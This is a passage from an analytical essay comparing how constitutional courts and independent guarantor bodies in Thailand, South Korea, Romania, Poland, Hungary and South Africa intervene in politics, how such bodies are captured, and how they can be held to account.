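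Other decisions give the court's defenders more support. In January 2024 it removed Saksayam Chidchob, a Bhumjaithai politician, from the cabinet for concealing his ownership of a company. A week later it cleared Move Forward's candidate for prime minister, Pita Limjaroenrat, of holding shares in a media company. In November 2024 it rejected a petition accusing Thaksin and Pheu Thai of trying to overthrow the constitutional monarchy. A court that always followed one side's wishes would not have made all three decisions. None of them brought down a government, though, and by late 2024 Pheu Thai was governing with the conservatives.

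The most systematic test is *Coloured Judgements?* (2019), in which the political scientist Björn Dressel and the legal scholar Khemthong Tonsakulrungruang examined how judges voted in major political cases between 1998 and 2016. The title refers to the yellow shirts of royalist protesters and the red shirts of Thaksin's supporters. Dressel and Khemthong found growing signs of politicisation after 2006 in both who joined the court and how its members voted.

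Studying individual votes is better than counting verdicts because it can show whether judges with different backgrounds treat the same case differently. But many of the most important decisions were unanimous, and a 9–0 vote provides no evidence about such differences. The judges may have agreed because the law was clear or because the appointment process had left no dissenters.

Judges' votes also leave out cases that never reached the court. Suppose two parties each break the rules ten times. Petitioners bring all ten cases against one party but only two against the other, and the judges convict in half of each party's cases. The first party then has five convictions and the second has one, although the judges treated both alike. The election commission's decision to refer no member of Bhumjaithai shows how much can depend on which cases are sent to the court.

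### A substitute for the king

Eugénie Mérieau, a scholar of Thai constitutional law, argues in *Thailand's Deep State, Royal Power and the Constitutional Court* (2016) that the establishment built up the court to act as a kind of surrogate king. She describes a "deep state" of soldiers, judges and bureaucrats who act largely outside the control of elected governments. For decades they had relied on King Bhumibol to settle crises. In 1992, for example, he summoned the prime minister and the protest leader and told them on television to stop. But he was old, and they doubted that his successor would have the same authority. Her explanation fits Hirschl's theory of threatened elites, except that the threat was a royal succession rather than a lost election.

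In April 2006, the king declined a request from Thaksin's opponents to appoint a prime minister and told senior judges to sort out what he called a mess. The Constitutional Court annulled the April election two weeks later.

Mérieau's theory explains the timing better than the simpler claim that judges disliked Thaksin, who had been in power for five years by then. Its predictions for the period after the king died in October 2016 are less clear. The court later dissolved three more parties, which could mean that it had become the arbiter the establishment wanted, or that fear of the succession was never the main reason. The theory also explains little about the court's origins, since many of the 1997 reformers wanted cleaner politics and had no deep state to protect.

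### Which part of the design did the damage

The vague ethics standards do not explain most of the court's record. They led to the removal of Srettha and Paetongtarn and to the trial of the 44, but they date from the 2017 constitution, and the court had already removed three prime ministers by then. Clearer wording would have helped Paetongtarn, but Samak was removed under quite a precise rule and would have needed a court that could fine him instead.

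The power to dissolve parties did more harm, directly ending one government and excluding about 260 party executives from politics over five rounds of dissolutions. Germany's constitutional court can also ban parties but has done so only twice, both times in the 1950s, so the power alone does not lead to repeated dissolutions. It also matters that German judges need support from both government and opposition to be appointed, and that Thai law has allowed dissolution for campaign offences that other countries punish with fines or prison for the people responsible.

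Coups made both problems worse. Soldiers replaced the judges during the Thai Rak Thai case, which prosecutors had brought before the coup, and added the retroactive bans. The constitutions written under military rule extended the grounds for dissolution, introduced the ethics standards and ended voters' power to choose senators. The court that existed before the coup annulled an election but never removed a prime minister or dissolved a large party. It lasted only eight years, so its record is only suggestive evidence.

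The way members of the court and the commission are appointed is the fault most likely to outlast the army's influence. The collusion case suggests that a party can gain control of the Senate without the army's help, and through it influence both bodies for years. Returning to the elected Senate of 1997 would not fully solve this, because critics said that Thaksin had won that Senate over. Requiring nominees to win votes from both government and opposition would be safer. But a constitutional amendment needs the support of at least a third of the senators, so changing how the Senate is chosen or what it controls would require the agreement of at least 67 of its 200 members.

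## Interventions and captured bodies in South Korea, Romania, Poland and Hungary

Thailand's Constitutional Court has repeatedly overruled voters, but other courts have used similar powers with better reason. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed an elected president in April 2025 after he had sent soldiers to parliament. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 on evidence that is much harder to judge. In Poland and Hungary, the problem was instead that governments had filled supposedly independent bodies with allies, who stayed in office after voters replaced those governments.

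### South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled parliament, of paralysing the state. A military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's. Soldiers went to the parliament building and to the election commission, whose computer systems Yoon wanted checked for signs of fraud. Within three hours, 190 of parliament's 300 members had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

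Removing a South Korean president requires the votes of two-thirds of parliament and then of six Constitutional Court judges. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes. The opposition had 192 seats, so at least twelve members of his own party voted to impeach him. The court then held eleven public hearings. Millions of people had already seen much of the evidence on live television. A special forces commander also testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber, which Yoon denied.

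On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon had chosen one of them, and his party had nominated another. The judges accepted that the opposition had made governing difficult, but held that he should have responded by political means. Bias is unlikely to explain the ruling, because the court had rejected several of the same opposition's other impeachments that year, including one against the prime minister.

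But parliament had already ended martial law four months before the court ruled, with help from crowds outside and from soldiers who were slow to obey. The court removed a president who might have tried again, and it nearly lacked the judges to do so. Three of its nine seats were empty when parliament impeached Yoon, and the prime minister, as acting president, refused to fill them. With only six judges, a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office. Parliament then impeached the prime minister too, and his replacement appointed two judges on 31 December.

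### Romania

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23 per cent of the vote. Most pollsters had put him in single digits, and he reported spending nothing on his campaign. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released declassified intelligence reports. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

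The reports described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and a user who paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. They suggested that a foreign state was involved but offered no public proof of who had directed the campaign. Romanian journalists later reported that one of the governing parties had paid for an online campaign that ended up promoting him.

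The recount had found no counting fraud. The court objected to hidden money and to the online campaign's influence on voters, and it is very hard to measure how many votes either changed. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check it.

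| | South Korea | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Martial law and soldiers in parliament | Suspected online manipulation and hidden campaign funding |
| Main public evidence | Live broadcasts, the decree, testimony in open hearings | Declassified summaries of intelligence |
| Who else had to agree | Two-thirds of parliament | Nobody |
| From ruling to new vote | 60 days | 149 days |
| Reaction of the losing side | Yoon's party accepted the ruling, and its candidate conceded the new election | Georgescu called the ruling a coup; the loser of the new election conceded, then asked the court to annul it |

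The best argument for annulling Romania's presidential election is that investigators could not have finished before the run-off, and a winner who had cheated would have been president by the time they did. But the court cancelled more than nine million votes on evidence the candidates had no chance to contest. The annulment also kept the outgoing president in office beyond his term, until he resigned in February 2025 under threat of suspension.

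In March 2025 the election authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and the court upheld their decision. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round in May. He and Georgescu had won about 37 per cent between them in November, so any backlash was smaller than it appears when Simion's result is compared with Georgescu's 23 per cent alone. The governing parties' candidate came third, so if the judges meant to save those parties, they failed. Simion lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 54 to 46 per cent.

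### Poland's blocked repairs

When voters replace a government that has captured independent bodies, the new government has two bad options. It can leave the appointees in place and let them block the policies it promised, including any reform to restore the bodies' independence. Or it can remove them, which shows later governments how to get rid of officials with protected terms.

Law and Justice governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. In 2015 it put three judges on the Constitutional Tribunal in seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. Two years later it gave parliament the power, previously held by judges, to choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth-Branch Institutions* (Kosař, Šipulová and Kadlec 2024) calls Poland the "prototypical example" of capture by politicians. By the time Donald Tusk's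 coalition took office in December 2023, well over 2,000 of the country's roughly 10,000 judges had been appointed or promoted through the new council.

Tusk's coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, too few to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice. An override takes 276 votes if everyone is present. In 2024 parliament passed a law to let judges elect their representatives on the council again. Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which had also been captured and could block the law.

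The government also acted against the tribunal without passing new laws. In March 2024 the lower house resolved that the tribunal could no longer do its job lawfully, and ministers stopped publishing its rulings. They had some legal support, because the European Court of Human Rights had held in 2021 that a panel with one of the irregular judges on it was not a lawful court. But most of the tribunal's judges held their seats lawfully. Whatever its motives, the government was deciding for itself which rulings counted and so escaping the tribunal's check, as Law and Justice had done in 2016 when it refused to publish rulings it disliked.

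The hardest problem is what to do about the judges whom the council nominated. Dismissing them all would be quick, but many were ordinary lawyers who applied by the only route available, and their dismissal could cast doubt on their rulings in divorce and debt cases. The Venice Commission opposed summary dismissal in 2024, arguing that a government must not break the rule of law while restoring it. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* reports Scheppele's objection that the commission deferred too much to the existing legal position and ignored how it had come about. Reviewing each judge separately would be fairer but slow. A panel that decided ten cases a week would need almost four years to review 2,000 judges, about as long as a parliamentary term.

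The dispute spread to elections in June 2025, when Karol Nawrocki, the candidate backed by Law and Justice, narrowly won the presidency. A Supreme Court chamber had to confirm the result, but its judges had all come through the disputed council, and European courts had already ruled that the chamber was not an independent tribunal. The chamber confirmed the result, Tusk's government let Nawrocki take office, and he gained the veto power Duda had held.

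Even the blocked law might not have been the best remedy, because judges can capture a council too. Kosař and colleagues say this happened in Slovakia and Georgia, and they propose making councils part of a fourth branch, independent of both judges and politicians.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Hungary's new government, unlike Poland's, had enough votes to amend the constitution alone. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, ending 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz.

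Orbán's appointees were still in place. Fidesz had changed the rules so that it could choose constitutional judges without the opposition. In June 2025 parliament made Péter Polt, the long-serving chief prosecutor, president of the Constitutional Court. His term as prosecutor would have ended in 2028, but he had just begun a 12-year term as a judge, less than four months before he would have been too old to be elected, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025). Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, had sided with Fidesz in some of its most important cases when he was a constitutional judge, according to Telex's *Novák's successor elected, Tamás Sulyok is the new President of Hungary* (2024).

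A Hungarian president has modest powers. He can send a bill back to parliament once or refer it to the Constitutional Court. Several appointees acting together posed a greater danger. *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes how a Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could have vetoed the budget, and the president could then have dissolved parliament if it had no budget by the end of March.

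Magyar first told Sulyok to resign. Sulyok instead appealed to the Venice Commission and asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use constitutional amendments to dismiss officials. Daily News Hungary reported that seven of the court's 15 judges withdrew because of a conflict of interest, leaving eight when the court needs ten. Ordinary impeachment was no more promising, because it requires an intentional breach of the law and the Constitutional Court makes the final decision (Sándor Palace, *Questions addressed to the Venice Commission*, 2026). Sulyok had been president of that court until 2024.

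So the government used its two-thirds majority in parliament to adopt the Seventeenth Amendment on 13 July. The amendment ended Sulyok's term in a single sentence. It also reintroduced a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them, including Polt. Other clauses abolished the Budget Council's veto, restored the court's power to review tax and budget laws, and let the judges elect their own president again.

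In August parliament elected András Baka to replace Sulyok, by 140 votes to six (ICTJ's *Hungary Elects Supreme Court Judge Ousted by Orban as New President* (2026)). Orbán's government had forced Baka out as head of the Supreme Court after he criticised the government's treatment of judges. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that his removal had violated his rights.

### Whether the removals were justified

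In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends Sulyok's removal as an exceptional and temporary measure. In 2025 Sulyok signed, without comment, an amendment that allowed the government to suspend dual nationals' citizenship and helped it to ban Budapest Pride. Chronowski thinks he invoked constitutional principle only when his own job was at stake. She also argues that the clause removing him was not aimed at him personally, since parliament remained free to re-elect him. This argument is weak because Tisza controlled the vote and had spent months demanding that he leave office.

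Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts the need to restore the rule of law but says the plans to remove Sulyok and Polt lacked "due process safeguards". The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, objects that the amendment changes Hungary's balance of power in ways that will make it harder to resist the European Union. Gizińska reports that about 70 per cent of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal, but this does not refute the critics, since fixed terms exist partly to protect unpopular officials.

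The worry about precedent is serious but easy to overstate. Fidesz had already used a very similar constitutional clause to end Baka's term, so an unscrupulous government with two-thirds of the seats did not need a new example. The precedent is more likely to influence a government that cares about its reputation, which can now say that democrats did the same.

Some critics think the amendment removed too few people. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, would have ended the terms of every constitutional judge whom Fidesz chose without meaningful opposition involvement. They would also have given today's opposition a real say in choosing the replacements. Their criterion is better than age because it concerns what was wrong with the appointments. But it would have emptied much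 of the court at once, so the outcome would have depended on the new appointment rules, and the amendment did not give the opposition a real say in appointments.

They also criticise the plan to let judges start the recall of the head of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. Parliament had not settled the details when they wrote, but they expected a recall to need two-thirds of the judges who voted. If 60 per cent voted against him, he would stay in office even though most of his voting colleagues were on record as wanting him removed. They would have preferred parliament to remove him directly and give its reasons.

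The government's haste is harder to defend than its aims. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) notes that the government gave the public five days to comment on the draft, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills. A Venice Commission delegation discussed the timing with ministers in early July, and parliament adopted the amendment 11 days later. The commission has still not given its opinion. Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) reports that the commission postponed the case, that the government then added questions about the planned new constitution, and that a decision is now due on 11–12 December, almost five months after Sulyok left office.

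In August the Constitutional Court rejected four petitions against this amendment and an earlier one. The majority relied on a restriction that Fidesz had written into the constitution in 2013, which lets the court review how parliament adopts an amendment but not its content. Polt, who was about to lose his seat, dissented and wanted the court to find a way round the restriction. The rulings count against the view that Orbán's judges would always do what Fidesz wanted. But the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi, in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), thinks the majority also took the most convenient course, since it spared the judges from saying what kind of regime they had served. The rulings also don't show how the same judges would have treated the new government's ordinary laws, which they can review in full.

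### Abusive borrowing

Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which Baka called a purge. The measure looked normal because many democracies make judges retire at a fixed age. Rosalind Dixon and the American scholar David Landau call this tactic "abusive constitutional borrowing" in their 2021 book of that name, which describes how would-be authoritarians copy the institutions of liberal democracies and use them against democracy.

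They distinguish four methods. A government may copy an institution's form without its substance, adopt part of a foreign design but leave out the safeguards, ignore the conditions that made the original work, or turn an institution against its original purpose. Their deliberately minimal standard of democracy requires free elections and a real chance that the government will lose and leave office, so they worry most about changes that tilt elections towards those in power.

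Four scholars, Tushnet among them, reviewed the book in *Democratic Decay* (2021), an issue of a Canadian law journal. Hirschl praised it but pointed out that it does not prove that governments borrowed from one another, and that hollow versions of courts and due process existed much earlier, as in French-ruled Algeria. He also doubted the remedies, since people who are good at distorting constitutional rules can distort new ones. The American constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson wrote that telling use from abuse takes deep knowledge of a country, and that experts will still disagree in good faith about who the villains are. Ginsburg concluded more broadly that the spread of constitutional courts had rested on an untested assumption that insulating judges would keep them out of politics.

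Levinson's point matters in Hungary, where both governments used a retirement age to remove particular judges. Dixon and Landau's minimal standard helps distinguish the two cases. Retiring four judges while giving the court more power over budgets does little to tilt elections. The new term limits are more worrying because, although term limits are a respectable democratic device, these remove many of the government's most experienced opponents from the next election. An amendment in June barred anyone from serving more than eight years as prime minister, counting past service, which rules out Orbán. The Seventeenth Amendment limits members of parliament to 12 years, also counting past service. Gizińska calculates that 22 of Fidesz's 52 members will be unable to stand again, while Tisza, a new party, will lose far fewer. The Constitutional Court held that it could not review the content of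 these limits.

### What separates the four cases

The clearest difference between the South Korean and Romanian cases is that the Romanian court could act alone. In South Korea, elected politicians from both sides had to agree before the judges could remove anyone, which made it harder to call the ruling a judicial coup. But requiring such agreement can also keep a case from reaching the court. A week before parliament impeached Yoon, his party defeated the first attempt by boycotting the vote. If the party had stayed united, the court would never have heard the case against a president who had sent soldiers into parliament.

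Poland and Hungary differ more in how votes became seats than in what voters wanted. The parties in Tusk's coalition won about 54 per cent of the vote in 2023 and 54 per cent of the seats. According to Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Tisza also won 54 per cent of the vote but received 70 per cent of the seats. In 2022, Fidesz had won 68 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote. The Hungarian government justifies its amendment by citing an exceptional mandate from voters, but an electoral system that Fidesz had designed for its own benefit made the amendment possible.

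The same figures show the limits of requiring a two-thirds vote for appointments. The rule works in Germany because no party can normally reach two-thirds alone, but in Hungary one party can, and could again after the next election. Magyar has promised wide consultation and a referendum on a new constitution. Unless that constitution changes the electoral system or guarantees the opposition a role in appointments, another party with little more than half the vote could fill the same bodies with its own people.

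Four countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. South Korea had better evidence, wider agreement and a faster new election than Romania, so comparing the two cannot show which of the three did the most to make the losers accept the result. South Korean voters had also seen the court remove a president in 2017 without disaster, and may have trusted it for that reason.

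We also cannot know what would have happened without these interventions. Georgescu might have governed within the law or dismantled it, and Sulyok might have signed everything Magyar sent him. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a commission that deters a government from cheating seldom makes the news. Hungary's removals are less than five months old, and their main test will come when Tisza loses an election.

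## How an independent body can be held to account

The rules that protect honest officials from removal also made partisan officials hard to remove when governments changed in Poland and Hungary. An independent body has to answer to somebody, and the difficulty is choosing whom. Khaitan proposes that a guarantor should be independent of people who are able and willing to break the rule it protects, and accountable to people who are able and willing to uphold it. A guarantor will usually need independence from the governing party, and sometimes from large companies. It might answer to opposition parties, civil society groups, regional governments, international organisations and the independent press.

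### Trustees and agents

This principle explains why *Guarantor (or the So-called “Fourth Branch”) Institutions* compares guarantors to trustees. An agent acts for a principal, who can give new instructions or end the arrangement. A trustee looks after something for other people's benefit, on terms that they cannot change at will. Suppose a woman leaves money in trust for her grandson's education. If he demands it at 17 to buy a motorbike, the trustee should refuse, but must still show him the accounts. A court can also replace a trustee who steals. Similarly, opposition parties may demand that an election commissioner explain a ruling, but they may not dictate future rulings.

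*Captive Guardians*, by the Indian research group Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, uses the same distinction to criticise India's election commission, national auditor and two other oversight bodies. It argues that the founders made these bodies "administratively useful" but never gave them real independence.

The comparison with a trust is weakest on who wants the rule upheld, because in politics that keeps changing. An opposition party wants strict limits on the government's campaign spending but may be less keen on limits to its own. It would probably not complain about a miscount in its favour, and its interests reverse once it wins power. A commission that answered only to the opposition would therefore face a different kind of partisan pressure. It is safer for a guarantor to answer to several groups that distrust one another.

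Gómez Yuri and Loayza Jordán (2024), in *Fourth-Branch Institutions and Political Oppositions*, doubt that any institution can rise above party politics. They draw on four Latin American cases in which oversight bodies and opposition parties helped or fought each other, and conclude that the opposition's behaviour heavily influences what such a body can achieve. They accept that officials will sometimes consider party alignments to protect their institution, as long as they avoid both expanding their own power excessively and "near-cowardice". This standard is realistic but hard to apply, because outsiders will struggle to tell whether a commission that puts off a corruption inquiry until after an election is prudent or frightened.

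### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when elected politicians should give power to officials they cannot direct. He argues that they should do so to make commitments credible, because some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them, and politicians facing an election are tempted not to. He rejects the more common answer, that experts know more, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister.

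Commitment problems occur all over government, however, so this reason alone could justify handing over almost everything. Tucker therefore adds other conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list, which amounts to this:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Public preferences about it are reasonably stable, and it concerns a serious social cost.
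3. Politicians would find it hard to commit themselves to the policy.
4. The available tools work, and outside experts can judge how officials use them.
5. Officials will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or that shift political power.
6. Legislators are able to oversee both the officials and the arrangement itself.
7. Officials can earn enough esteem for doing the job that they will stick to it.

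Counting votes easily meets Tucker's conditions for delegation because the goal is clear, nearly everyone shares it, and politicians are tempted to cheat. Drawing electoral districts seems to fail the fifth condition, since moving a boundary can move a seat from one party to another. Applied strictly, the conditions would return districting to the legislators who gain most from it. Tucker wrote them mainly for central banks and economic regulators. For elections, the fifth condition makes sense only if one also asks who would otherwise make the choice.

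The fifth condition is hard to apply even to central banks. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* points out that monetary policy now significantly affects who gains and who loses, so taking the condition literally would mean ending central bank independence. It considers that as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked. Tucker could reply that a side effect is different from a choice. A bank that raises interest rates to control inflation may hurt borrowers without having chosen to make them poorer. Nearly every decision about voter registration also helps some party. A similar distinction would let a commission enforce a registration deadline but not choose the deadline because of whom it excludes.

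*Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker 2020) divides accountability into two parts: officials answer to the legislature for how they do the job, and legislators answer to the people for creating the job and letting it continue. Both parts require legislators to understand what they have delegated. Tucker doubts that many legislators could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend, but thinks they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. He therefore prefers a law that sets an inflation target to one that prescribes a formula.

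Tucker's central bank exists "at the assembly's pleasure" and an ordinary law can change or abolish it, so it is not a fourth branch. Voters can punish legislators who abolish it and cause inflation but, as Rodrik's distinction implies, perhaps not legislators who take over the vote count. Tucker's second kind of accountability therefore works for a central bank but may fail for the guarantors that matter most, which is a good reason to entrench them. But entrenchment weakens the claim that today's voters have agreed to the arrangement, and other ways of holding the body to account have to make up for that.

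### Eight mechanisms

All eight mechanisms in this table can correct something, and people who want to direct the body can abuse all of them.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What it can correct | How it can become control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The body's own members | Arbitrary or inconsistent decisions | Ministers insist on approving the reasons first |
| Hearings | A parliamentary committee | Neglect and poor explanations | The governing party threatens officials in the middle of a case |
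| Audit | Outside accountants | Waste and theft | A ministry uses the findings as a pretext to cut funds |
| Court review | Judges, after a complaint | Unlawful or unreasonable decisions | Judges make the decision themselves |
| Cross-party removal | Legislators from several parties | Misconduct and incompetence | One party has enough votes alone |
| Override | The legislature | A general rule that most voters reject | A majority reverses a ruling against itself |
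| Expiry and renewal | The legislature | A mandate that has lost its support | A majority threatens to let the body lapse |
| Citizens' panel | People chosen by lot | Judgements far from public opinion | Whoever picks the questions and advisers steers the answer |

A body's reasons are most useful when it commits to them before it knows whom a decision will help. Tucker wants agencies to publish the principles that will guide their discretion, so that anyone can check later decisions against them. Thailand's election commission did not publish such principles for its seat formula in 2019. Tucker also wants committees to make decisions, with one vote per member, partly because this brings disagreements into the open.

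Some work has to stay secret for a time. Bank supervisors say they cannot publish the condition of a bank, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. Corruption investigators have a similar excuse for secrecy while a case is open, but much less of one once it is closed. A decision to drop a case against a powerful person needs published reasons at least as much as a decision to prosecute.

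Independent bodies can explain their decisions to parliament at hearings. South Africa's constitution requires its watchdogs to report to the National Assembly at least once a year. Bulmer (2019), in *Independent Regulatory and Oversight (Fourth-Branch) Institutions*, suggests that a constitution could also require a full debate on such reports, so that a government cannot easily ignore criticism. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) infers from Tucker's approach that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object publicly and explicitly. Ministers who attack a commission in parliament have to defend the attack, which they can avoid by telephoning its chair instead. Montenegro's national auditors do not have to account for any opinion or decision unless they have committed a crime. This protects them from harassment, but it also lets them avoid difficult questions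 that they should answer.

An audit can find missing money, but it can't show whether a ruling was biased. In the Bahamas, the auditor general checks the accounts of the commissions that oversee the civil service, the courts and the police. Someone must also check the auditor general's own accounts, but the person who does so is the minister of finance, a member of the government whose spending the auditor general examines.

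### Courts, removal and override

Court review is stronger, because a body has to obey the judges. Tucker would vary how closely judges examine a body's decisions. If the body meets his conditions and no basic right is at stake, they should ask only whether its decision was unreasonable. If a basic right is at stake, they should also ask whether the body interfered with it more than necessary. They should reconsider the merits only when a body fails his conditions and a basic right is at stake. By this standard, judges should closely examine a commission's decision to strike 10,000 names off the electoral roll, but give very little scrutiny to its choice of ballot boxes.

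Tucker argues that courts cannot remedy a democratic deficit, because a decision can be lawful even if no elected politician chose the policy behind it. His example is American competition law, where judges made a major change of doctrine decades ago that he thinks legislators should have made.

How easily a bad official can be removed depends largely on the grounds the law permits. In Slovakia, parliament can remove the public defender of rights only after a criminal conviction or an illness that prevents work for at least three months. This leaves little room for political judgement, but parliament cannot remove a defender for incompetence. Kenya's grounds include incompetence, which is vaguer, but its procedure limits political discretion. Anyone may petition the National Assembly. If the Assembly finds the complaint justified, the president must appoint a tribunal, whose recommendation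 is binding.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to dismiss a commissioner stops a party with 60 per cent of the seats from removing an honest one, but it also lets a party with 34 per cent keep a corrupt ally in office.

An override changes an official's decision but leaves the official in office. Tucker would allow one only if a statute explicitly provides for it and politicians tell the legislature and the public when they use it. In Canada's well-known version for courts, legislatures can set aside certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time. No Canadian parliament may sit for longer than that, so voters get a say before any renewal. An override suits a general rule, such as which identity documents voters must show. It should not extend to particular decisions, because a majority could then overrule the vote count that removed it from power.

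### Expiry and citizens' panels

Tucker says the legislature's key role is to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal an agency's mandate. An expiry date forces it to decide. After the Watergate scandal, the US Congress created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, under a law that would lapse unless Congress renewed it. The law lapsed in 1992, after a long investigation of Republican officials. Congress revived it in 1994, then let it lapse permanently in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of the Democratic president, Bill Clinton. Both parties may have learned how dangerous a prosecutor with so few limits can be, or may have come to dislike scrutiny, and an expiry date lets legislators act on either motive.

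Whether a commission ends or continues by default matters more than the date set for its renewal. In a parliament of 100, 34 members can end a commission if renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, but the same number can save it if ending it takes two-thirds. A compulsory review every ten years, with the commission continuing by default, would produce most of the debate with much less risk to the commission. But it would do less to answer Jefferson's complaint about earlier generations binding later ones, because a body could survive with the support of just over a third of the legislature.

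Citizens' panels avoid the legislators' conflict of interest, since members chosen by lot have no seats to lose. In 2004, British Columbia, Canada, brought together 160 randomly chosen residents to examine its electoral system. After studying it for most of a year, they recommended a form of proportional representation. About 58 per cent of voters agreed in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60 per cent the government required. The panel shows that ordinary people can handle a technical question about elections. But it was reviewing a law, so it is only indirect evidence that citizens could question a commission effectively about its past decisions.

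A panel might be most useful for value judgements, such as how much inconvenience to voters is acceptable to prevent fraud. It would be poorly suited to investigating theft, which takes accountants and time. Its members also go home afterwards, so a parliament or a court needs to check whether anyone acted on what they said.

### South Africa's Public Protector

South Africa has used most of these mechanisms on a single office, the Public Protector. In her report of 19 March 2014 on President Zuma's home at Nkandla, Public Protector Thuli Madonsela listed five improvements unrelated to security: a visitors' centre, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure, a chicken run and a swimming pool. She told Zuma to pay a reasonable share of their cost, reprimand the ministers responsible and respond to the National Assembly within 14 days. He responded on time but did not pay.

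Parliament should then have questioned President Zuma. Instead it set up two committees, endorsed a report by his own police minister that cleared him, and passed a resolution absolving him of all liability. This was in effect an override, although no law gave parliament that power.

Two opposition parties, the Economic Freedom Fighters and the Democratic Alliance, went to court, as one would expect from Khaitan's principle. Eight days before the hearing, Zuma circulated a draft order under which he would pay. In *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others*, Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016), writing for a unanimous court of eleven, held that Madonsela's remedy was binding and parliament's resolution was invalid. He gave the Treasury 60 days to work out the sum, and Zuma 45 days to pay once the court had approved it. The bill came to about 7.8 million rand, a small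 fraction of what the state had spent on the property.

Under the ruling, an official who disagrees with the Public Protector may ask a court to set the remedy aside but may not simply ignore it. The constitution lets the Public Protector "take appropriate remedial action", a phrase that leaves unclear whether the action is binding. *The powers of the South African public protector* argues that the court got this wrong because it ignored the constitution's text and history. Govender and Swanepoel (2020), in *The Powers of the Office of the Public Protector*, describe the remedies as binding in certain circumstances, and say that the ruling and an earlier one significantly changed the effect of the office's findings. The office had mostly reported before and could now give orders, so the quality of its holder mattered more.

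Busisiwe Mkhwebane succeeded Madonsela in October 2016. The following June, in a report on an apartheid-era bank rescue, she instructed the chair of a parliamentary committee to begin amending the constitution to change the mandate of the central bank, another guarantor institution. The central bank went to court, and a judge set the instruction aside within two months. In 2019, in a second case about the same report, the Constitutional Court found that she had not been honest about her investigation and upheld an order that she personally pay 15 per cent of the central bank's legal costs.

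Court review worked here, but somebody had to bring each case. A central bank can afford lawyers to do so, but a junior civil servant who receives a mistaken but binding order may have to obey it.

Courts could annul the decisions of Busisiwe Mkhwebane, South Africa's Public Protector, but could not dismiss her. The Democratic Alliance began the process of removing her in parliament in early 2020. An independent panel led by a retired Constitutional Court judge found that she had a case to answer, and a committee then held long public hearings. On 11 September 2023 the National Assembly voted by 318 to 34 to remove her for misconduct and incompetence, the first time it had removed the head of a chapter 9 institution. Removal required at least 267 of the 400 votes, and the governing African National Congress had 230 seats, so it needed at least 37 votes from other parties.

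Such broad agreement is strong evidence that the removal was not simply the government's revenge. The process was also slow, lasting three and a half years and ending about a month before her term would have expired.

Mkhwebane's suspension is harder to defend than her dismissal. Once a parliamentary inquiry has begun, the president can suspend the Public Protector without anyone else's approval. President Cyril Ramaphosa did so in June 2022, days after Mkhwebane had sent him questions about a theft of cash from his farm. A lower court thought the suspension might have been retaliation, but the Constitutional Court later held it valid. Her deputy took over the inquiry into the theft and cleared Ramaphosa. He may well have deserved to be cleared, and Mkhwebane's record gave good grounds for suspending her. Even so, the person under investigation was able to suspend the investigator for 15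 months on his own authority, although dismissing her required a two-thirds vote in parliament. A judge or a cross-party committee could decide on suspensions instead.

The Economic Freedom Fighters, who had gone to court in 2016 to make the Public Protector's remedies binding, voted against removing a later holder of the office, and a month after the vote she joined them in parliament. They may sincerely have believed she was the victim of a vendetta. But they had gone from enforcing one Public Protector's findings to shielding another from the consequences of her own, which shows how little we can rely on any one party to hold a guarantor to account.

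### Who guards the guardians

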